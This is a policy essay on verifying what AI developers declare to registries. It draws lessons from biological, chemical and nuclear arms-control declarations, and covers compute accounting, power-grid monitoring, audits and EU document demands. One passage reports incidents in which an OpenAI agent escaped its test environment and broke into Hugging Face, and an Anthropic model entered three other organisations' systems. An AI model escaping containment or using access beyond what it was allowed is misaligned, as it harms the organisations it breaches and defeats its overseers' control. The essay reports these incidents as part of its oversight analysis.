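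The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and nothing agreed so far will stand unless the parties agree on the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse and return the parties to where they were in 2021. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that some delegates were already wondering whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Even if the parties agree in December, the report would only recommend more talks on verification to the 2027 review conference.

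### Adding inspections later

Governments agreed to exchange declarations in 1986 and had finished the forms by the following April. Thirty-five years after some of them first tried to negotiate verification, they still have not settled which group should discuss it. Declarations were easier to accept because each government controlled what it wrote, whereas inspections would take away some of that control. Any government that might lose from inspections could block them.

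The declarations helped later negotiators. The Protocol built on the existing forms, and Tóth borrowed their starting date of 1946 for past weapons programmes. But the declarations did not make governments more willing to accept visits. Delay may even have made some less willing, because a government that starts secret projects while nobody is checking has more to hide when someone proposes checks.

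Inspections should be easier to add to a national AI registry, because a legislature can pass a law without the consent of every company it covers. Companies can still lobby against inspections, and they will have more reason to once they have built their businesses around unchecked filings. A legislature can avoid a second fight by putting the power to inspect in the original law and delaying its use. Illinois has done something similar by requiring audits from 2028, and the European Union gave developers a year before its enforcement powers began.

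An international AI registry would have the same problem as the BWC if its members had to agree unanimously to every new power. Its founders could reduce this risk by agreeing from the start that inspections will begin on a fixed date unless a majority votes to postpone them. A government that opposed inspections would then need a majority to postpone them, whereas under the BWC's consensus rule it can block them alone.

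## Checking what AI developers declare

Careful questions make it harder for developers to be evasive, but officials still can't tell from the form alone whether the answers are true. The table lists the main ways to check the answers, from the cheapest to the most intrusive.

| Check | What it can test | What it misses | Correctness or completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings and public releases | Name, owners, release dates, rough spending | Unreleased models; how spending divides between runs | Mainly correctness |
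| Reports from cloud providers and chip sellers | Number of chips, dates of use or sale | What the chips did | Mainly completeness |
| Electricity data and satellite images | Location and size of large sites | Small sites; which model a site trained | Mainly completeness |
| Protected whistleblowers | Anything an employee has seen | Projects that few people know about | Both |
| Independent audits | Procedures, security, risk assessments | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope | Correctness |
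| Document demands | Any recorded fact an official thinks to ask for | What nobody wrote down | Mainly correctness |
| Repeated tests | Declared abilities and safeguards | Models the developer does not hand over | Correctness |
| Inspection of training records on site | Training compute, amount of data, number of runs | Machines somewhere else | Correctness, and completeness for that site |

The intrusive checks mostly test correctness, because an inspector in a data centre sees only that data centre.

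### Public records and supplier reports

Company registers can confirm a developer's identity, and the developer's public statements give a rough idea of its computing power. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the computers it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The total was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

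If all those machines had been Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, 1.9 gigawatts would have powered about 1.5 million of them. At 40% of their top speed, they could have performed nearly 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for more than 180 training runs at the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. An estimate this rough would expose a company that claimed to own almost no chips, but not one that left a single run off its declaration.

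Suppliers have better information. Epoch AI, a research group, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main companies that rented computers to OpenAI in 2026, so an official with their invoices could account for most of OpenAI's computing.

A developer that owns its data centres has no such invoices, so the official would need the chip sellers' records instead. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites.

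### A worked example: one declared training run

Suppose a developer declares one training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 25,000 rented H100s over 140 days. In the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training, an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they achieve only a fraction of that speed, known as utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the total is

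25,000 chips × (140 × 86,400) seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The cloud provider can confirm the number of chips and the dates, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' top speed. Given these figures, the run could have used at most 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

Below that ceiling, the total depends on utilisation, which the developer measures itself. A claim of 32% would put the total at 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold. An official could not reject that claim without seeing how fast the machines had processed the training data. H100s also work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the ceiling. The form should ask for the utilisation and the type of arithmetic as well as the total.

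Chip-hours are more useful for finding a run the developer has not declared. Suppose it rented the 25,000 chips for a full year and secretly used them to train a second model of the same size. The two runs would take 168 million chip-hours, leaving 51 million for everything else, such as serving customers and small experiments.

| Use of the 25,000 chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Rented for 365 days | 219 million |
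| Declared training run | 84 million |
| Other work the developer can document | 51 million |
| Unexplained | 84 million |

If the developer said that the chips stood idle for those 84 million hours, its electricity bill would show otherwise. A busy site of this size draws about 40 megawatts (MW), including cooling, based on the figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). If the developer said that customers used the chips, an official could ask for the records of their requests and compare them with the company's sales. To hide the second run, the developer would have to falsify several sets of records so that they agreed.

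*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method it calls compute accounting. The developer keeps a record of what its chips did, a checker confirms the entries, and the developer then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

A lower threshold leaves less margin for error. A gap of 7 million chip-hours, about 3% of the year's total, is enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. The method also fails if the developer trained the second model on chips that the official does not know about.

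### How large a hidden run could be

Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on such small buildings. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

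Parshall calculated that training a much larger model, of 10²⁷ FLOP, within two years would take about 19,800 H100s running continuously in 8-bit arithmetic. They would draw 32 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise that load, and all are in heavily documented industries.

The two-year limit assumes that an international agreement has slowed AI progress. Parshall estimated that at today's pace, training runs longer than about four and a half months aren't worth starting, because a run started later with better hardware and methods would overtake them. Finishing in that time would take more than 100,000 chips.

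A training run divided among many small sites would be harder to find. Rahman (2026) estimated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could pass 10²⁶ FLOP this way, but would need about $3.8 billion of hardware. By Rahman's estimate, the resulting model would be no better than one trained in a single place with about a fifth of the computation.

Researchers disagree about whether a government could find those small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection becomes intractable as sites shrink, since 100 chips fit in a shipping container and millions of ordinary businesses each use as much electricity. Parshall is more hopeful if the government can read electricity meters, because AI chips run at a steady rate day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they close.

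Some small sites would draw power through a larger business's meter, and Parshall would rely on random inspections to find them. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed about 130 small sites among 235,000 possible hosts, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. On less favourable assumptions, the number needed rises to about 6,700 a year, and to about 40,000 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

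An electricity company has found loads this small before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites in British Columbia. Parshall estimated that each site used roughly as much as sixteen H100s with their cooling. The company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

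The two papers differ mainly in what they assume the checker can do. Parshall assumes a government that trusts its own electricity data and can enter thousands of businesses a year. New York could in principle do both, but no state is likely to search that many businesses to enforce a registry when the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they thought the upper end would be difficult. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so even the smallest facility in that range could exceed the American threshold. A government might manage to build one, but a private company would have to hide the chips from its lenders, suppliers and electricity company as well as from the registry.

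These estimates may not hold for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if developers keep getting better at training across scattered sites, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

A known site's power use can also show what the site is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces no steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether readings from a meter outside the operator's control could distinguish the two. Their method caught at least 96% of training runs declared as customer service when the operator did not try to disguise them. With a day of readings, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise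 the researchers found.

All of the data was simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The 96% figure came with a 1% false-alarm rate. If that rate applied to every five-minute reading, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, so an official would have to judge a whole day's readings together.

### What employees can reveal

Invoices and meters don't show why a developer trained a model or what its tests found, but employees may know both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. It separately lists staff interviews, in which people who are hiding something may contradict one another. How well either works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

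Hardware increases the number of people who could report a developer. Parshall estimated that 130 small sites would need at least one or two full-time repair technicians, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. Changing a model's safeguards may involve only a few engineers, so a report is less likely.

Starting in January 2027, a year before the state's audits begin, developers in Illinois will have new duties on internal whistleblower reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Information from employees could therefore reach the state before any auditor's report. Officials would still have to confirm it, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

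### Audits in Illinois and the missing audit in California

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

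Suppose a developer's published framework promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons before employees use it. An auditor can ask for the dated test results and the date employees got access. Testing the model a month after that date would be a breach. But if the framework never promised such tests, an auditor who checks only compliance may have nothing to report, even though the model is just as dangerous.

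*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would check a developer's claims about safety and security throughout a model's development and use. Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products, according to the paper. It also proposes a scale of assurance levels, which would set out what a reader has to assume in order to trust an audit's conclusions. The scale would help an official distinguish an audit based on documents the company selected from one in which the auditor examined the company's systems.

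California does not require frontier AI developers to undergo audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state would probably enforce its law, SB 53, only in fairly egregious cases. The group was campaigning against copying SB 53 nationally, but the state's own expert report had already concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary.

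That document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". In an analysis of SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen the community of evaluators who could verify companies' claims. They expect many governments to want assurance that a developer has tested a model properly before releasing it. They also say the state will need new methods to deal with AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up.

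They call SB 53 a "critical first step", a more favourable view than the campaign group's, though both want more verification than the state has now. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen works at the California office that receives the reports.

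*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing technical standards in law but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check a company's most recent commitments.

### Document demands and the first European cases

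Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to supply technical documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code.

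The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that leaves a document out of its answer therefore risks a fine even if the document reveals no other breach. Officials still have to ask for the right information. A request for the company's safety policy will produce a policy, while a request for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP since August 2025, whether or not the model was released, makes the company commit itself to a complete list.

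The first serious test of these powers concerns the summer's hacking incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both developers had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal questions, including some on security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

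In early December, more than four months after Anthropic's first disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Document demands can correct an incomplete account, but they are too slow to stop a model that is already causing harm.

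They may also not apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never intended a real-world test, and a regulator could reply that the hacked companies were real. A registry law could avoid this dispute by stating that officials may ask about internal tests.

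### Repeating the tests and inspecting the records

An official with access to a model can repeat the developer's tests, but must first know that it is the same model the developer tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the code and weights under test match those the developer trained or released. They also point out that the science of testing models is still young. If a repeated test gives the same score, the declared score was probably correct, but the model may still have a dangerous ability that neither test revealed.

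Checking the training itself requires records that usually stay inside the company. During a long run, developers save copies of the partly trained model. An inspector could start from a randomly chosen copy, repeat the declared steps on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. In the worked example, a thousand H100s could repeat 0.1% of the run in three and a half days. If several randomly chosen stretches match, the developer's account of the data and the computation is probably true.

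Special hardware might eventually check some declarations automatically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure devices fitted to AI chips that could confirm how much computation and data a run used and how many parameters the model had. The devices could not report on data centres that lack them, so they would do much more to make declarations correct than to make them complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that many such technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. It also notes that confirming a model's size does not show whether limiting size makes anyone safer.

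### AI hardware is easier to find than a weapons laboratory

The arithmetic in the worked example has no equivalent in biology. Nobody can use a laboratory's floor area and electricity bill to calculate how many germs it has grown. The purchases for Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's small germ plant, formed no suspicious pattern, whereas nobody could assemble 25,000 advanced AI chips without drawing attention.

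The chips also come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. A government could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, but not every fermenter and bag of growth media, which breweries, hospitals and drug companies also buy.

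This advantage lasts only until training ends. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it requires far fewer chips than training it. If the company uses it only internally, outsiders have no release to notice. Training runs for small models are also hard to spot. A run of 10²³ FLOP, the threshold that some proposals set for models trained mainly on biological data, would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three days, at a site far smaller than satellites can reliably identify.

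### The trade-secret objection

A developer can object, as American officials did to bioweapons visits, that an inspector who learns how the company works could pass that knowledge to a rival. A competitor who saw the chip-hour table in the worked example would learn how large the company's next model is and roughly when to expect it. Training methods and data are even more sensitive. There is also a physical risk. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes data centres as often vulnerable, since damage to cooling systems or transformers can put large clusters out of action.

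According to the same analysis, data centres are hard to conceal. This weakens the case for keeping their locations secret from a regulator, because a saboteur with satellite images can already find the largest ones.

Protecting methods and data takes more care. Officials can start with totals, such as chip-hours and electricity use, and ask for details only when the totals do not add up. Inspectors can read the most sensitive records on the company's premises without taking copies. They can also rerun part of the training on a secured computer that shows only whether the results match. Developers already accept less than complete secrecy when they show confidential accounts to financial auditors and run their models on other companies' machines.

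*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power among the inspectors. It proposes checking only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that uses the monitoring equipment. Until the technology for confidential checks works, developers would have to rely on inspectors' discretion and on penalties for leaks. That may be acceptable for an audit within one country, but a developer has good reason to refuse if the inspector works for a foreign rival.

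### When a rival state does the checking

The United States cannot fine a Chinese developer acting with its government's support or order it to produce its invoices, and China cannot do either to an American developer with the same backing. The state that makes the declaration may also control the electricity data, the cloud provider and the police who would investigate a leak. Parshall's method of searching the power grid depends on trustworthy meters, so it would lose most of its value in that case.

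Foreign governments can still check declarations with satellites and spies, because neither requires permission. Chip records are partly useful. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company and attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole, which gives a foreign government a national total but no list of users.

Scher and Thiergart, who had the US and Chinese governments in mind, recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Checking what the chips do is much harder. Repeating part of a training run to check it would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak or alter anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A host could also obstruct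 visitors, as Soviet officials did in 1991 when they kept rooms closed by claiming a quarantine.

The American and Chinese governments do not yet need any of this. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

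A promise about military decisions is among the hardest to check from abroad. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a glance looks much the same on paper as one who studies it. Incident reports are somewhat easier to check, because a victim in the other country may have its own records of the attack. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier still, but no account of the talks mentions one. If the two governments want to begin with a declaration they can test, each could list its data centres above 10 MW and the number of chips at each site. The other side could compare the list with satellite images before asking to send an inspector.

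## Keeping a registry useful over the years

The number of BWC returns has risen, reaching 113 in 2024. People who distrust unchecked declarations often say that they get worse over time, because officials notice that nobody tests the answers and put in less effort each year. Any decline must therefore be in how accurate or detailed the returns are, or in what other governments do with them.

### The evidence for decay

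To prove that returns have become less accurate, someone would have to check samples from the 1990s and the 2020s against outside evidence. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) has no mandate to do that, so most of the evidence for a decline is specialist opinion.

For *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University held 37 interviews with 53 specialists between May 2023 and January 2024. Twenty-three of the interviews were with national delegations, including 17 from governments that file regularly. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and counted how often each theme came up. They did not check any returns for accuracy, so their results show what experienced users worry about but do not measure how many returns are wrong.

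Many interviewees worried about missing or inaccurate information, especially deliberate concealment, but they also described honest causes. Governments have different ideas of what counts as biodefence, key terms change meaning in translation, and an official with little time may submit the declaration without checking it.

Several delegations said they start from the previous year's return and update it. This saves effort, and most laboratories keep the same name and address. But a reader can't tell whether an official checked an old entry or just left it in place, and a mistake can survive for years.

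None of this proves that the returns used to be better. The study cites Marie Chevrier (1998) and Hunger and Dingli (2011) for the view that patchy participation, doubtful accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis had limited the returns' value from the beginning. Chevrier was also one of the 53 interviewees, so these assessments are not fully independent. Still, if the faults were already there in 1998, the system was weak from the start rather than declining over time.

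The case that the questions are outdated is stronger. Scientists can now do some research in a small laboratory that once required large-scale production, so floor areas and staff numbers are a poorer guide to what a laboratory can do. News of an unusual outbreak appears online long before the return that covers it is due the following April. A form filled in as carefully today as in 1992 can therefore give other governments less new information.

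### What happens after a government files

Each government decides whether its return is open to the public or restricted to the parties. The ISU posts the return untranslated on its online platform and counts it, but no official has the job of reading it.

The returns are also hard to compare. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) describes a mixture of scanned forms, electronic templates and free-text annexes. The ISU takes its statistics from the cover sheet, which governments fill in differently. It can report how many governments ticked "nothing to declare" but not whether the world's declared biodefence laboratories have grown.

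Language is another barrier. Of the 437 returns filed from 2017 to 2021, 67% were in English, 8% in Russian and 1% in Chinese, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The ISU has no budget for translating returns. One interviewee in the Johns Hopkins study recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for human translation, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. The platform the ISU relaunched in March 2024 offers machine translation, but the ISU announced that the feature would work only on public returns because it sends the text to outside software.

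Most returns are not public. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page lists every government that has filed, but visitors can open a return only if the government that filed it has consented. From 2017 to 2021, governments made 35% to 40% of returns public. The share was 35% in August 2025, the unit's head told delegates (United Nations, 2025).

At those rates, outsiders could read between 32 and 37 of the 92 returns filed in 2021, and about 36 of the 102 that had arrived by mid-August 2025, so the growth in filing has added almost nothing to the public record. Some of the secrecy may be accidental. Interviewees suspected that certain governments had chosen to restrict their returns years ago and never reconsidered, or did not know that their returns were restricted. Several pointed out that governments publish similar or more sensitive facts in other international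 reports.

Officials can read the restricted returns, but the ISU's survey of national contact people showed that they mostly don't. In the same survey, 77% saw value in discussing the returns collectively. Discussion may work better than urging each government to read 113 documents alone, because a small country could learn from it without translating or analysing anything.

The treaty has a formal procedure for governments to ask each other questions, but interviewees in the Johns Hopkins study thought it too heavy for a query about a form and wanted something more collegial. If an office asked every government two or three questions each year, no government would have reason to feel singled out.

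Reading the returns would not take a large staff. One analyst spending two days on each of the 113 returns from 2024 would need 226 working days, or about a year. Follow-up and translation would add to that, but the main obstacle is that governments disagree about what an analyst should be allowed to do.

In the August 2025 debate, Switzerland wanted the ISU to describe trends in what governments declare, not just count the returns. Bhutan agreed, as long as the aim was to help governments improve and not to rank their compliance. Iran wanted the ISU to exclude open sources, such as news reports, and use only official information. The chairman's draft from the BWC Working Group that October would have let the ISU compile "factual information" from the returns to help governments see overall trends. Under Iran's condition, the ISU could report that a country had declared two laboratories but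 not that its scientists had published work from a third.

### Why the forms have hardly changed

The parties last changed the forms in 2011, but only slightly. Their last major change was in 1991. They made no changes in 1996, possibly because the Protocol negotiators were already considering better declarations. The conference of 2001 and 2002 adopted no final declaration. In 2006 governments proposed new wording for the forms but agreed only on procedures, such as electronic filing.

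Between 2018 and 2020, governments submitted ten working papers on the declarations. Several of the proposed changes were modest. One would have made clear that Form A covers civilian as well as military biodefence. Another would have added short descriptions to the yes-or-no answers on national laws in Form E. A third would have extended Form G to vaccine plants licensed by a foreign government. The parties agreed on none of them, because any change needs consensus.

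Consensus is harder to reach when governments think a proposal is aimed at one of them. Russia proposed a form on military biological work abroad. Several people in the Johns Hopkins study thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate help for poorer countries. One said the information would be interesting in principle, but that Russia's apparent motive made the proposal impossible to take seriously. The existing forms do have a gap here, but a government that supports closing it may appear to endorse Russia's accusations.

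Delegates disagreed even about a timetable for reviewing the forms. The October 2025 draft proposed one review in each five-year cycle. Iran had already asked delegates to delete a similar sentence, arguing that such updating happens automatically in practice, but the forms have gone fourteen years without a change, which suggests that it does not.

CBW Events reported that two diplomats tried in February 2026 to settle a paragraph on possible improvements but failed, partly because delegates could not agree on whether or how it should list existing proposals. When the talks resumed in August, Russia pressed for a promise that the parties would consider proposals already made. A Peruvian facilitator drafted a compromise that balanced changes to the forms against voluntary measures. Iran and the United States both asked for more time, according to CBW Events.

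Australia caused the last delay. Its small delegation had been unable to attend all the parallel meetings and was seeing the text for the first time. Later that afternoon, it sent word that it had no objection. After more than three years of talks, the delegates had provisionally agreed on paragraph 13, which was about improving the forms, but they had not changed any of the questions on them.

### Declarations for other weapons

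If inspection keeps declarations in good order, declaration systems with inspectors should deteriorate less over time than those without. Comparisons with declaration systems for conventional, chemical and nuclear weapons partly support this.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms has no inspectors. Since 1993 it has collected yearly reports from governments on their imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. About 120 governments a year took part at its peak in the early 2000s, but by the late 2010s the number had fallen by around half or more. Much of the drop came from governments that had traded nothing and stopped sending a form to say so. Less information was therefore lost than the drop in reports suggests, but readers can no longer tell whether a government that sends no report had no trade or failed to report it.

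Outdated questions do not explain the decline, because experts review the register every few years. In 2003, they extended it to smaller artillery and portable anti-aircraft missiles. The register also has a check that the BWC lacks, since the buyer and the seller of a tank should both report it. Their figures often disagree, and the disagreement can last for years because there is no inspector and no office that can demand an answer.

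UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a closer match for an identity registry that companies fill in once and then forget. It legally requires every country to control materials that terrorists could use to make weapons of mass destruction, and to report on how it does so. A committee reads the reports, but no inspectors check them. Of 193 countries, 185 have sent the first report, 124 have since added information and only 38 have submitted an action plan, according to Smith and colleagues. After the first report, the resolution relies mainly on updates that countries send when they think it appropriate or when the committee asks. A first filing rate close to 100% is therefore weak evidence that a registry will still be current ten years later.

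The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, they made about 240 visits a year to the roughly 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection. That is about one visit per plant every twenty years, although inspectors went to the riskier plants more often. By July 2023 they had also confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

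Some declarations were late or incomplete despite inspection. The United States filed its declaration on private industry in 2000, about three years late. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when it joined in 2013, and amended its declaration repeatedly over the next decade as inspectors found gaps. Countries' trade figures also still conflict. Smith and colleagues mention MATCH 2.0, a prototype digital ledger that researchers designed to resolve such discrepancies.

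Nuclear safeguards offer the best before-and-after comparison. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it carried out in other buildings on the same site. The earlier inspections had tested whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had done little to test their completeness.

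The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to detect traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran had not signed the protocol when an opposition group exposed its hidden facilities in 2002.

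### How much the comparison proves

High participation does not require inspection, since BWC returns rose without it. But participation can also fall without inspection, as it did in the arms register. The difference between the two systems is probably due more to the ISU's training and outreach.

The comparison gives more support to inspection as a way to correct declarations. Syria kept amending its account because people with the power to question it kept doing so. But the chemical inspectors also work for an organisation with several hundred staff and a legal mandate to analyse what countries declare, while the ISU has neither. Analysis and persistent questions alone might have led to some of the corrections.

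Governments also choose where to accept inspection. They may have agreed to it for chemical weapons because large chemical plants are easier to recognise and check than biological laboratories. In that case, this difference would explain part of the chemical declarations' better record. A system with inspectors will also have a longer list of known errors than one without them, because inspectors look for errors. Syria's many amendments show that somebody was checking its chemical declaration, even though they make the chemical declarations look worse than the BWC's.

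The nuclear case avoids some of these problems because it compares the same system before and after a change. But the IAEA had inspectors throughout. The reform also widened the questions, let inspectors visit more places and brought in new kinds of evidence at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The case does show that inspectors can miss the most important activity when the declaration they are checking is narrow.

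### Who would read an AI registry

An AI registry has a great advantage over the BWC because it has very few filers. If ten large frontier developers each sent New York a summary of internal risks every quarter, the state's office would receive 40 documents a year. An analyst who spent three days reading each one and two more pursuing questions would need 200 working days, or about a year. It would be harder to find an analyst who can recognise an evasive account of a model's abilities and does not already work for a developer.

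Officials should have a legal duty to read what developers submit, because an office under pressure will put more visible work first. A law could require officials to send each developer written questions at least once a year and to record whether the answers settled them. Every developer would receive questions, so receiving them would not imply suspicion. The questions would also show companies that officials read their submissions.

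Officials need to be able to compare answers from year to year. Numbers should go in fixed fields with fixed units, and the system should mark each field that has changed since the last filing. For a field that hasn't changed, the company could enter the date someone last checked it. Companies could then reuse last year's answer openly, but a careless company would have to either check the answer or sign a false date.

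AI tools could do some of the comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that governments could use them to find inconsistencies between successive BWC returns for a person to review, though they found that nobody had yet used AI for this reporting. A registry of AI developers would have an extra problem if its office used a commercial model from one of the companies it oversees. The office might have to enter rivals' secrets into that company's product and rely on it to check the company's own filings without bias. Running a model on the office's own computers would protect the secrets but not remove the possible bias.

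### What the public sees, and when

The public will see New York's incident reports only as anonymised totals. With perhaps ten companies in the registry, a total of three incidents could mean that one troubled developer had all three or that three careful developers had one each. The office could also publish figures that reveal no secrets, such as the number of late filings, the number of questions it has asked and the number still unanswered.

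The BWC's experience with restricted returns suggests that confidentiality should expire unless renewed. A government that has once marked its returns as restricted can leave them closed indefinitely without reconsidering. In an AI registry, a company could mark individual fields as confidential, as some delegations have suggested for BWC returns, but it would have to renew each request every year and give a reason. Fields it did not renew would become public after a warning.

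Many commercial secrets in this industry also lose value quickly. Knowing how much computation went into a new model helps a competitor in the month of its release, but much less two years later, when the developer has replaced the model. Publishing such figures after two years would let outside researchers look for contradictions that officials had missed. Details of how a company protects its model weights should stay confidential for longer, because a thief could still use them.

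### Changing thresholds and renewing filings

The BWC's five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. On the estimates cited earlier, the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight or nine months. Over five years it would fall by a factor of about 100 to 180. Over one year it would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8, a change officials could manage in a yearly review.

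California, New York and Illinois put their threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their statutes, so changing it takes a new law. California's technology department will recommend updates every year, but legislators don't have to act on them. The European Union can change its threshold faster because the AI Act lets the European Commission amend it through a delegated act. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the governments in the Council object, normally within three months.

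A quick procedure can also weaken a registry. An official who wanted to please the industry could raise the threshold until almost nobody had to file, and might call the change a technical update. Before any change, the office should therefore publish its reasons and estimate how many developers would join or leave the list. The office could be allowed to lower the threshold or add a question by itself, while a large increase in the threshold would need a vote in the legislature. Companies would reasonably object that this favours more regulation, so an added question should lapse after three years unless the office shows that it has used the answers.

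New York's two-year renewal applies only to a developer's identity filing. Information about models comes from other reports that the state requires, which do not depend on the two-year cycle. This separation matters because companies replace models within months. A developer that replaced its leading model every four months would go through six of them between renewals.

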